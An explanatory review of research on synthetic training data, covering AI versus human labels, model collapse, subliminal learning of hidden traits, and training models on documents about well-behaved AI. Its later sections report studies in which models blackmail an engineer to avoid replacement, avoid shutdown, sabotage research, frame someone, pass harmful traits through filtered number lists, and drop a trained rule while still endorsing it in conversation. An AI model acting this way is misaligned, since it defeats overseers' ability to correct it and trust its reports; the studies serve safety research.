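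Low agreement can occur when all the answers are about equally good, because small differences between raters then matter more. But the psychiatrists' ratings differed in consistent directions, with average gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one described putting immediate safety first, another giving more weight to keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasising cultural context. Averaging their scores could reward a response that none of them would recommend. Three psychiatrists are too few to represent the profession, and they saw single messages without a patient's history. Still, hiring more experts would not by itself resolve a disagreement about what good care is.

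### What counts as a better answer

Whether AI labels can be better than human ones depends on what the labels are meant to measure. If the aim is to match what people prefer, the people concerned set the standard. Suppose a share m of them prefers answer A. Two people chosen at random then agree with a probability of:

m² + (1 − m)²

If 75% of people prefer the same one of two answers, two people chosen at random agree 62.5% of the time. A judge that always chooses the majority's answer agrees with a random person 75% of the time. An AI judge can therefore be better than one hurried rater. But it can't predict the majority's preference better than the majority itself, so at best it matches the combined labels of many people.

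Lee found that PaLM 2 L agreed with human labels on 78% of summaries, while people agreed with one another on 73 to 77%. The model could have reached 78% by predicting typical preferences well. The comparison also favored the model, because its 78% came only from cases where the human rater had been confident.

When the goal is correctness, AI labels can be better than human ones. Suppose seven out of ten raters prefer a well-written proof with a hidden mistake to a clumsy but valid one. An AI judge that finds the mistake and correctly prefers the valid proof would agree with only three of the raters. If judges were scored by their agreement with people, this one would score lower than a judge that made the same error as the majority.

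The harmlessness result falls between these cases. Human raters found the AI-feedback model harmless more often than the one trained on human labels. This is possible because the people who made the training labels had chosen the safer of two answers, while the final raters judged each answer separately. The AI judge may have judged harm more consistently than the labelers did. In mental health, the psychiatrists disagreed about the standard itself, so someone would first have to decide whose standard an AI judge should apply.

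### Where people still judge

Human judgement remains most useful where mistakes are serious, where models are weak, or where the goal is to learn what particular people prefer. Lee and colleagues recommend trained human experts as the standard for medicine, law and employment, although AI feedback did well in their experiments. In these fields, a developer may need separate labels from each expert, since an average would hide disagreements like those between the psychiatrists.

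Models can also miss details when they judge material other than plain text. *MM-RLHF* (2025), which introduced a dataset of answers to questions about images and video, used more than 50 annotators, supported by eight researchers. It found that people were better than models at spotting small errors, handling ambiguous questions and separating answers of similar quality. Models still helped by expanding the annotators' explanations. These judgements date from early 2025, and newer models may have narrowed the gap.

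Developers can also collect preferences from users, who know what they wanted from an answer but have less reason than paid annotators to read both answers carefully. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users answers from two different models, using each user's choices to estimate how attentive they are, and training only on labels from attentive users.

Because human time is expensive, some researchers try to get more from each judgement. The annotators who needed seven minutes to compare two long answers took only 9% longer when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. A model then used the marked faults to create further comparisons, so each session produced about ten training pairs instead of one. Melikidze and colleagues hope their method of choosing which answers to compare will help in specialist fields and languages with little data, where human labels cost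 the most. They tested it with a model as the annotator, so they have not measured how much it saves with human raters.

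## When does training on model output make models worse?

A biased judge or an unreliable generator does limited damage if it is used to train only one student. The damage can grow if that student's output is used to train a second model, the second model's output is used to train a third, and so on. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) define model collapse as a process in which each generation's output contaminates the next generation's training set, and the models gradually become less accurate representations of the original data.

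### How rare content disappears

Collapse can begin even if every model learns its training data perfectly. If one sentence in a corpus of 1,000 describes a rare disease, a perfect model of that corpus will produce such a sentence one time in 1,000 on average. When the model generates a new corpus of 1,000 sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. A second model trained only on that corpus would then give the disease a probability of zero, and no later model could bring it back. After ten rounds, the chance that the disease has vanished is about 84%. A subject that fills half the corpus has practically no chance of vanishing in that time.

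Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare content early collapse. In late collapse, the output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. They prove that if each generation trains only on a fixed number of samples from the one before, a model that picks from a list of alternatives eventually produces only one of them. They also prove that a bell curve repeatedly fitted to its own samples narrows until it has no spread. But these proofs describe what happens after an unlimited number of rounds, and real models go through only a few.

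Sampling is the main source of error in this theory, and larger samples reduce it. Two other sources of error remain no matter how much text the models generate. A model may be too simple to represent the data, as when a single bell curve has to describe two separate groups. The training procedure may also favour the wrong solution. Both can add content that was never in the original data.

### Nine generations of a small language model

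Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125M, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They trained the next generation of the model on these continuations, which formed a dataset as large as the original.

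The researchers measured perplexity on real articles. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. The researchers reported that perplexity rose from 20 to 28 when later generations trained on none of the original text. They also gave 34 as the average for the model trained on real text, so the exact size of the rise is unclear. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly. Those models trained for ten epochs instead of five, however, so the original text may not explain the whole difference.

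In later generations, more of the generated text consisted of sequences that were very likely under the first model, which fits the loss of rare content. But later models also wrote some text that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a passage about English church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Discouraging repetition didn't help, because it made the models choose less suitable words, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

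Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which probably made the narrowing worse. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations, so it leaves out more rare text than random sampling does.

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, describe a three-stage process in which factual accuracy falls while the writing stays fluent, until the model is confidently wrong. A developer who checked only fluency would miss the loss of accuracy.

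### Replacing old data or adding to it

In the harsher of these two tests, each generation's text replaced everything that came before. Developers rarely do this, because they still have their old web crawls when they collect new ones. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared replacing the old data with keeping it and adding the new text. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the previous data or was added to it. In a third version, the latest model wrote enough text each round to match the size of the growing pool, but the researchers discarded all the older text.

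The table gives the loss on held-out stories. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, so a low temperature gives more predictable text.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, data added | Round 4, data replaced | Round 4, replaced by a growing synthetic set | Round 10, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 | 2.91 |
| The same, writing at low temperature | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | – | 9.85 |
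| Llama 2 design, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – | – |

Replacing the data made every model worse, and low temperature made the decline much faster. When the data accumulated, the loss fell slightly instead.

Models trained on the larger pool also took more training steps, so that fall in loss does not show that the synthetic stories were good training data. In a run with a fifth of the stories, adding three rounds of synthetic text lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28, but training on only the original stories for three epochs lowered it further, to 1.99. TinyStories is also an odd stand-in for human writing because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote it, and its simple vocabulary leaves little rare content for models to lose.

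The pattern was less clear for images. Models that generated faces got much worse when new data replaced the old, and slowly worse when data accumulated. With accumulated data, the faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear.

### Why the error stays bounded

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, building on earlier work. A model learns a linear rule from T noisy examples, each with d input values. It then produces new answers for the same inputs, the researchers add fresh noise, and the next model learns from those answers. The expected squared error after the first round is:

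c = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. With a variance of 1, ten input values and 111 examples, c is 10/100, or 0.1. After ten rounds, the errors are:

Data replaced: 0.1 × (1 + 1 + 1 + … + 1) = 0.1 × 10 = 1.0

Replaced by a growing synthetic set: 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) = 0.1 × 2.93 = 0.29

Data accumulated: 0.1 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100) = 0.1 × 1.55 = 0.15

When each batch replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of new error to the errors from earlier rounds. If the synthetic set grows each round, more of the new noise averages out, so round k adds only 1/k as much error. When data accumulates, the batch from round k makes up only 1/k of the pool, so its noise shifts the rule by 1/k as much and adds 1/k² as much squared error.

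| Rounds | Data replaced | Growing synthetic set | Data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the error with accumulated data never exceeds 0.164. The growing synthetic set does better than plain replacement, but its error has no upper limit.

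In this model, accumulating data keeps the error bounded, but the error is still larger than it would be without the synthetic batches. It would have stayed at 0.10 if the developer had ignored them, and fallen to 0.01 if all ten batches had been real. The synthetic answers add no information about the true rule, as the data processing inequality would suggest.

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, tested three ways of using real and synthetic data on two statistical problems and on fine-tuning language models. Their results further support the view that developers can contain collapse by choosing how they combine the data.

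### Eight meanings of one term

Some of the dispute over model collapse is about words. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, went through 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions:

| Definition | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic rise in error | Error on real data rises quickly and severely |
| Any rise in error | Error is higher than with real data alone |
| Diverging error | Error grows without limit over successive rounds |
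| Collapsing variance | Variety in the output shrinks towards zero |
| Changed scaling law | Extra data no longer lowers the error as real data would |
| Lost or blurred modes | Distinct kinds of content disappear or merge |
| Lost tails | Rare content disappears |
| Invented content | Models produce things that the real data would never contain |

In the linear model with accumulated data, error rises from 0.10 to at most 0.164. This counts as collapse under the definitions "any rise in error" and "changed scaling law", but not under "diverging error".

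Researchers have drawn different conclusions from the same experiment. In 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator over successive rounds on a mixture of real faces and its own accumulated output. A standard measure of error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad's group concluded that keeping the real data only delays the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same curve that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error stopped growing.

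Schaeffer and colleagues also apply their list to an earlier version of the OPT-125M study. They read its perplexity curve as rising at first, then settling 12.5 to 50% above the first model's. In their view, the strange new text counts as invented content, but the study shows neither diverging error nor a loss of rare content. They conclude that the catastrophic forms of collapse mostly depend on unrealistic conditions, such as deleting all earlier data, but that the loss of rare content is a real threat. Schaeffer was also one of the lead researchers on the accumulation study, so this assessment is not independent. Even so, the list makes it easier to see which results conflict.

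### Can a small synthetic share do harm?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, prove a result that sounds much more alarming. Even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic, adding more data can eventually stop improving the model. Their proof also uses linear regression. As the dataset grows, the error on real data approaches:

error floor = p² × m

Here p is the synthetic share, and m is the mismatch, the average squared difference between real and synthetic answers to the same inputs. To see why p is squared, suppose the true rule is y = 2x but the synthetic examples follow y = 3x. A model trained on 90% real and 10% synthetic examples learns roughly y = 2.1x. It is off by a tenth of the difference between the rules, so its squared error is a hundredth of the mismatch. Adding more data in the same proportions doesn't remove this error, because the estimate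 still settles near 2.1.

Any fixed share of synthetic data puts a floor under the error, but the floor can be very low. Suppose the mismatch and the variance of the noise are both 1, and the model has 1,000 parameters. The ordinary error from having too few examples is then about 1,000 divided by the number of examples. With a 50% synthetic share, the floor is 0.25, and the ordinary error falls to that level at 4,000 examples. With a 1% share, the floor is 0.0001, and the ordinary error doesn't fall that far until 10 million examples, so a developer could train for a long time before noticing the effect of the synthetic data.

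The proof also assumes that the synthetic share stays fixed as the dataset grows, that the synthetic source never gets closer to the real one, and that nobody filters the synthetic data. Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from that of the test data, so human writing could count as synthetic if it differed enough from the test text. The theorem is therefore about training on the wrong distribution, and model output is one example.

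The theorem assumes that the natural data perfectly represents the text the model is tested on. An unfiltered web crawl doesn't, and a cleaned-up rewrite may be closer to the test text than its source was. This helps reconcile the theorem with the experiments in which mixtures of web text and rewrites beat web text alone.

Dohmatob and colleagues also found that training on model output can harm larger models more, because they learn the faulty pattern more exactly. In their theory, the trend can reverse once a model is large enough relative to its data, although some damage remains. Their experiments, which included GPT-2 models trained on short stories, supported the theory.

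### Using synthetic data first

Training on all the synthetic data before the real data can remove the lasting error. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, compared this order with mixing synthetic and real data throughout training. They analysed stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure behind most neural network training. With mixing, the lasting error again grows with the square of the synthetic share. The error falls to zero as both datasets grow if the synthetic data comes first, even at the same synthetic share.

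In mixed training, synthetic examples keep pulling the model towards the wrong rule until the end. In the two-stage version, they only decide where the model starts when it meets the real data, and enough real data can correct a bad start. A good start still saves work. Li and Zou give an exact condition for a model with one parameter. Synthetic training helps if:

δ² + σ²/M < (w₀ − θ)²

Here θ is the true value of the parameter, w₀ is its starting value, δ is the error in the value implied by the synthetic data, M is the number of synthetic examples, and σ² is the variance of their noise. Suppose the true value is 2 and the model starts at 0, so the right-hand side is 4. If the synthetic data implies a value of 3, δ² is 1, and with a noise variance of 30, synthetic training helps once there are more than ten examples. If it implies a value of 5, δ² is 9, and no number of examples would help.

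The idea was also tested on language models with 16 million parameters, using real text from Wikipedia and synthetic text from DistilGPT-2, a small older model. When 30, 60 or 90% of the training text was synthetic, mixed training remained worse than training on real text alone. Training on the synthetic text first brought results closer to those from real text alone, especially in long runs.

In a second test, the researchers kept the amount of real text fixed and trained on synthetic text first. Synthetic text generated with DistilGPT-2's best settings consistently lowered the loss, and larger amounts lowered it further. When the researchers set the temperature so high that the output was very poor, training on it first made the final model worse. DistilGPT-2 had been trained on text from outside the experiment, so distillation probably explains part of the benefit.

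These models are thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, and the theory covers only a single pass through the data. The results justify testing the order of training at larger scale. They don't show that mixing is always a mistake, since the synthetic text was loose continuations rather than careful rewrites.

Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues studied a setting closer to commercial practice in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*. They built a tool, collapsebench, that runs repeated rounds of generation, filtering and training. They used it on continual pretraining, in which a pretrained model keeps learning from new text. Accuracy fell consistently over the rounds when the synthetic share was high. Realistic filtering reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. High synthetic shares can therefore harm models other than linear models and tiny networks, at least when the process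 repeats.

### What verification repairs

If the problem is a mismatch between real and generated data, removing the worst generated examples should help. *Beyond Model Collapse* proposes this, on the grounds that people and machines can tell good examples from bad more easily than they can produce good ones. It analyses the idea mathematically for simple classifiers.

In the regression example, a reliable verifier would in effect move the synthetic rule from y = 3x much closer to y = 2x.

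Checking generated text for accuracy can't restore what the generator leaves out. If a rare disease accounts for 1% of the real text but only 0.2% of the generated text, even a perfect check leaves its share at about 0.2%. Raising that share requires adding real text about the disease or prompting the generator to write about it.

### When selection narrows the data

A verifier can also cause the loss of variety it is supposed to prevent. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, consider institutions such as hospitals, which often can't share their records and so judge synthetic data against their own. A hospital that treats only adults might reject realistic records of children because they look unusual.

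The effect compounds over repeated rounds. If a developer keeps only the half of a bell curve nearest the middle, its standard deviation drops by about 62%. The next model learns from the narrower set, and the developer selects again. Qiao and colleagues prove that such selection eventually reduces variety to zero, even when old data stays in the pool. Without selection, keeping the old data preserves most of the variety. A formula they cite from Kazdan and colleagues implies that a bell curve with 100 new samples per round keeps, on average, about 98% of its original variance.

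They tested this with image generators. Ten parties each held a different, heavily skewed part of a dataset, and their images were the reference for choosing a quarter of each round's output. These are the results after ten rounds. Image error is the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. Coverage measures how much of the variety in real images the generator reproduces.

| How images were chosen | Everyday objects: error | Everyday objects: coverage | Faces: error | Faces: coverage |
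|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 106 | 0.48 | 96 | 0.28 |
| Closest to the average reference image | 116 | 0.35 | 87 | 0.46 |
| Closest to the centres of several groups | 102 | 0.40 | 87 | 0.48 |
| Using scores from all ten parties | 71 | 0.58 | 69 | 0.71 |

For everyday objects, both selection methods based on skewed references gave lower coverage than random choice. When the reference images showed only aeroplanes, the training set quickly lost variety. For faces, the same methods helped, probably because all faces share a basic structure that even a skewed reference captures. Combining judgements from all ten parties worked best on both datasets.

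The original training images were not in the growing pool, so this was a harsher test than ordinary accumulation. It also involved only images, but a similar process could affect language models whenever a developer repeatedly keeps the answers that one judge rates highest. The mathematics models that lost rare correct solutions during self-training may be an example, although nobody has established the cause.

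### AI text in web crawls

A developer who generates training text knows which model wrote it and what source material the model used, and can change the text's share of the training data or delete it. Web crawlers also collect AI text that other people have published, mixed in with human writing. This text may be useful, wrong or purely advertising, and the developer doesn't have the same control over it.

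AI systems could write a substantial share of the web's new text. At the rate Epoch AI reported for early 2024, OpenAI's models alone were writing about 36 trillion tokens a year. If the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens and grows by 10% a year, it gains about 51 trillion. Only part of OpenAI's output reaches public pages, and the size of that part is unknown. Some AI-written text has already reached training sets, as DeepSeek found with answers written by OpenAI's models.

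Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, study what a learner can do when it can't tell model output from natural data. In their setup, new data arrives in rounds, with a share α coming from the latest model and the rest natural. They first consider estimating an average from all the data so far. If α is at most one half, the expected squared error after t rounds falls in proportion to 1/t, the same rate as with purely natural data. Above one half, it falls more slowly, roughly as 1/t^(2(1 − α)). At α = 0.75, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 100 times as many rounds, compared with 10 times as many for natural data.

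For classification, the usual method of choosing the rule that best fits all the data can stop improving once α exceeds one half. Suppose the current model mislabels a certain kind of example. If the model supplies most of the new labels, most labels for those examples will be wrong, and the best-fitting rule will repeat the mistake. If most of the new labels come from natural data, the correct labels will eventually outnumber the wrong ones. Amin and colleagues also prove that other learning methods can reach the right answer at any level of contamination, as long as some natural data keeps arriving. But these methods ignore limits on computation, so they aren't yet practical for language models.

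This result is more hopeful than that of Dohmatob and colleagues, mainly because the synthetic source can change. The synthetic data in their theorem always has the same faults, whereas in Amin's model each generation that learns something also produces better data for the next, so the mismatch can shrink. The web is probably somewhere between these two cases, since newer models make fewer mistakes but old AI-written pages stay online.

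Developers can try to filter out AI text, but ordinary quality filters may miss it, as NVIDIA's did with poor machine translations. *Learning by Surprise* (2024) proposes a method that doesn't require knowing who wrote a document. It favours training text that the model predicts poorly, since models that train on their own output become overconfident about the next token. In its experiments on encyclopaedia text, more than half of the most likely next tokens had a probability above 0.9 by the fifth round of such training. Filtering for surprising text reduced collapse more than the other strategies tested. However, nonsense is also hard to predict, so on the open web such a filter would need a separate quality check.

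Shumailov and colleagues recommend keeping access to the original human data and continuing to collect new text that models didn't write. They expect this to favour developers who crawled the web before language models became common. Old crawls can preserve rare knowledge from before that time, but developers will still need new sources for later events.

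## What else does a model pick up from generated data?

Model collapse mostly concerns what generated data leaves out, but a model trained on generated text may also pick up preferences and habits from the model that wrote it, even when the text never mentions them. This can happen by accident, but developers also deliberately shape a model's conduct by training it on generated documents that describe how an AI system should behave.

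### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model can pass on a preference through lists of numbers, an effect they named subliminal learning. Their method has three steps:

1. The teacher gets an instruction saying that it loves owls, then continues short lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, such a teacher might write 654, 823, 571 and 298.
2. A program discards every answer that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format.
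3. A student that starts from the same model trains on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls.

The researchers then ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the students chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Traits also passed through code and written solutions to mathematics problems. In another test, Cloud and colleagues trained teachers to behave harmfully. The students picked up harmful behaviour from number lists, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

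Cloud and colleagues tested whether the preference passes on because owl-loving teachers use certain numbers more often. They shuffled the numbers across all the answers, which kept the numbers but destroyed their order. Much less of the preference then passed to GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, so most of the signal seemed to lie in the sequences. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found a different pattern in smaller models. They replaced every number with a random one, matching only how often each number came first in the teacher's answers. Training on these lists kept 40 to 92% of the effect in models with 160 million parameters, but only 5 to 36% in models from another family with about 1 billion.

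### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that started from different parameters, and they proved a theorem that helps explain why. In simplified form, suppose the teacher and student start out identical, and a little training changes the teacher's parameters by Δ. On an input x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) records how much each output changes when each parameter changes. One small training step towards the teacher's output moves the student's parameters by:

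student's change = η × J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ

Here η sets the size of the step. The dot product of the two changes is positive when they point partly in the same direction:

Δ · (student's change) = η × |J(x)Δ|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, whatever the input is about.

For example, suppose a teacher and a student model each have two parameters, a and b, which all start at 1. Each model's number output is a + b, and its owl score is a. Training raises the teacher's a to 1.2, so its number output becomes 2.2. Training the student to output 2.2 as well raises its a and b equally, to 1.1 each. The student's owl score therefore rises from 1 to 1.1, although none of its training examples were about owls. In a model with different internals, the owl score might not depend on either parameter, or might fall as a rises.

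The theorem gives the direction of a small step, not the size of the final effect, and it doesn't directly cover a teacher that differs from the student only in its instructions. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal calculations to push its output towards a trait. Blank and colleagues found that an instruction to love an animal works much like adding such a vector, and that the student learns a similar vector in training. When they removed the vector from the teacher but kept the instruction, the preference almost stopped passing to students.

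This also explains why some traits don't pass to students. For four of the 16 animals they tested on a Qwen model (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the vector did not make the model choose the animal, and students did not pick up the preference either.

A shared starting model helps a great deal but isn't necessary. Tang and colleagues trained many students on number lists while varying what the teacher and student had in common. The table covers their 160-million-parameter models. A student counts as a success if it chose the target animal with a higher probability than every control student did.

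| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The strongest results between different models often came after the students had trained for so long that they got worse at predicting ordinary text, so these results may overstate what would happen in practice.

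Preferences passed between different models more easily in on-policy distillation, where the teacher only scores text that the student writes. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The researchers had removed text that mentioned bears, but the teacher could still give the word "bear" a slightly higher probability wherever it might have come next. In a variant that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, leaving animal names out of the comparison greatly reduced the effect. Because the student writes the training text, inspecting that text can't reveal what the teacher passes on.

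### Filters and faithful paraphrases

Developers who rewrite web pages for pretraining want new wording with the same content. Gisler and colleagues tested whether the wording alone can convey a preference. They had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, with or without an instruction to love a particular animal. A second model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal.

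Students trained on 10,000 of these paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of the neutral teacher, and eagles 11.1 points more. The effect was only two to three points for elephants and wolves, and was not statistically significant for owls. The effect was about as strong when the original sentences were hostile to the animal. When a dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased sentences such as one calling dolphins "vicious bullies", its students still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often.

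Having a different model rewrite the data does not reliably solve the problem. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that a preference passed between model families through ordinary written answers, and survived both filtering and paraphrasing by another model. This case is less mysterious than the number lists, because the answers did contain faint hints of the preference. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) cites follow-up work in which people and AI judges could often spot those hints by reading the data.

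Other researchers are building tools to find signals that a reader would miss. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that recovers a hidden trait from a dataset and puts it into words. The method also worked on preference pairs that a model had selected, but not written, while influenced by an instruction. A model that filters or ranks training data may therefore influence a student too. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning in eight new kinds of task and describes a method that can identify and prevent it without making the student worse at the task.

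### How fragile is the effect?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, and leaves the original ones fixed. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with medium-sized adapters and disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters.

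Feng and colleagues showed that this was partly due to the learning rate. Nief's team had used the same rate for every adapter size, although small adapters need higher rates. With the rate tuned for each size, the smallest adapters had the strongest effect, though developers might have expected such a constrained update to be safer. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its parameters trained. With 500,000 lists, however, training all the parameters also passed on the preference strongly. Feng and colleagues suggest that both small adapters and large datasets favour simple solutions, and that a general preference for cats is a simpler way to fit the lists than memorising them.

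Nief and colleagues also found that the preference often appears only when the student's prompt resembles the prompts it saw in training. One student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13.0% with no system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. This limits the effect in ordinary use, but also means a test with the wrong prompt could miss it.

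Testing only for the teacher's known trait could also miss other traits the student has picked up. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students also acquire similar traits, such as a liking for a related colour, and that a similar trait can pass more strongly than the original.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

The deliberate method is easier to explain, because the documents openly describe the conduct they are meant to teach. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested it by pretraining language models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. The models differed mainly in their training text about AI. For two of them, about 1% of the training text was generated stories, articles and papers in which an AI faces a serious choice. The AI behaves well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

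The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. One action was harmful but useful to the AI, such as avoiding shutdown. The generated documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions, but not those in the second.

| Pretraining text | Harmful choice, situations in the documents | Harmful choice, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
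| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary web text had only a weak tendency to choose well, and the documents about bad conduct did little more than remove it. The documents about good conduct had a much larger effect, which carried over to situations those documents did not describe.

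The effect also lasted through later training, in which all the models learned from the same examples and preference pairs, including some about safety. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Even the model that had read about badly behaved AI did better than the ordinary one. Adding the documents about good conduct lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

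These results come from choices between two written options. Tice and colleagues did not test what the models would do with real tools over a long task, and they did not use reinforcement learning in post-training.

### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic tested a similar approach on its own models, in scenarios where an AI can act. In one, the AI learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it can use for blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a base model on generated documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and on fictional stories about admirable AI characters. This lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. This constitution describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The model learns about it directly, whereas in the original Constitutional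 AI a judge used a list of principles to compare answers.

They also compared different kinds of example conversations. The starting point was Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
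| The same kind of scenarios, with the AI also explaining its values | 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone taught the model surprisingly little. Conversations in which the AI advised a user facing a dilemma worked best, although the AI took no action in them. It took about 85 million tokens of explained scenarios to match the result of only 3 million tokens of these conversations. As the last step in making the data, Claude rewrote each answer using the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%, so most of the benefit depended on the quality of the answers.

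Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the effect lasts by applying reinforcement learning to four versions of a smaller Claude model. The three versions trained on the constitutional documents kept their advantage throughout. Anthropic has used these methods on every Claude model it has released since Opus 4.5, but it also made other changes to training, so the behaviour of those models doesn't show how much the documents contributed.

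### Training a character

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published an open method for giving a model a consistent personality. They wrote short first-person descriptions of 11 characters, including a humorous one, a loving one and a harmful one, and trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to adopt each character. They first had a larger model answer in character and trained the smaller model to prefer those answers to its own. They then had the smaller model generate 10,000 reflections on its new character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and trained it on those.

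The second stage relies on the student's own writing to fill in details missing from the description. Maiya and colleagues cite subliminal learning as one reason to expect this to work, because the writer and the student come from the same model.

The researchers compared the full method with the first stage alone. In one test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation and the trained model continued it. A classifier then tried to identify the character from the continuation. With the full method, the classifier's score (1 is perfect) rose from 0.79 to 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma 3 4B. When users told the model to stop acting, the trained characters also generally held up better than ones produced by a system prompt or a steering vector. These tests show that the character resists prompts, but the researchers did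 not test whether it survives further training.

### How easily later training undoes the lesson

In Tice's and Anthropic's tests of persistence, the later training rewarded good conduct or at least did not oppose it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tried a harder case in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of generated documents about a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading ships. The model then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which obeying the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time.

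The researchers repeated the experiment but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favoured profit. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so questioning it would not have revealed the change.

The documents also did less to teach rules that the later examples never demonstrated. For two such rules, GLM-4.5-Air's compliance rose from 19% to 53%, but a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's rose only from 26% to 37%. Another Gemma model followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a control when it learned from examples, but only 8 points more often when it was trained with reinforcement learning instead.

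Baines and colleagues used an invented world and a much simpler pipeline than Anthropic's, so their figures may not apply to Claude. But their results are compatible with Anthropic's. Generated documents seem to determine a model's behavior where later training does not, and they seem to lose much of their influence when later training encourages the opposite behavior. Kutasov and colleagues likewise do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

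### Keeping records of where data came from

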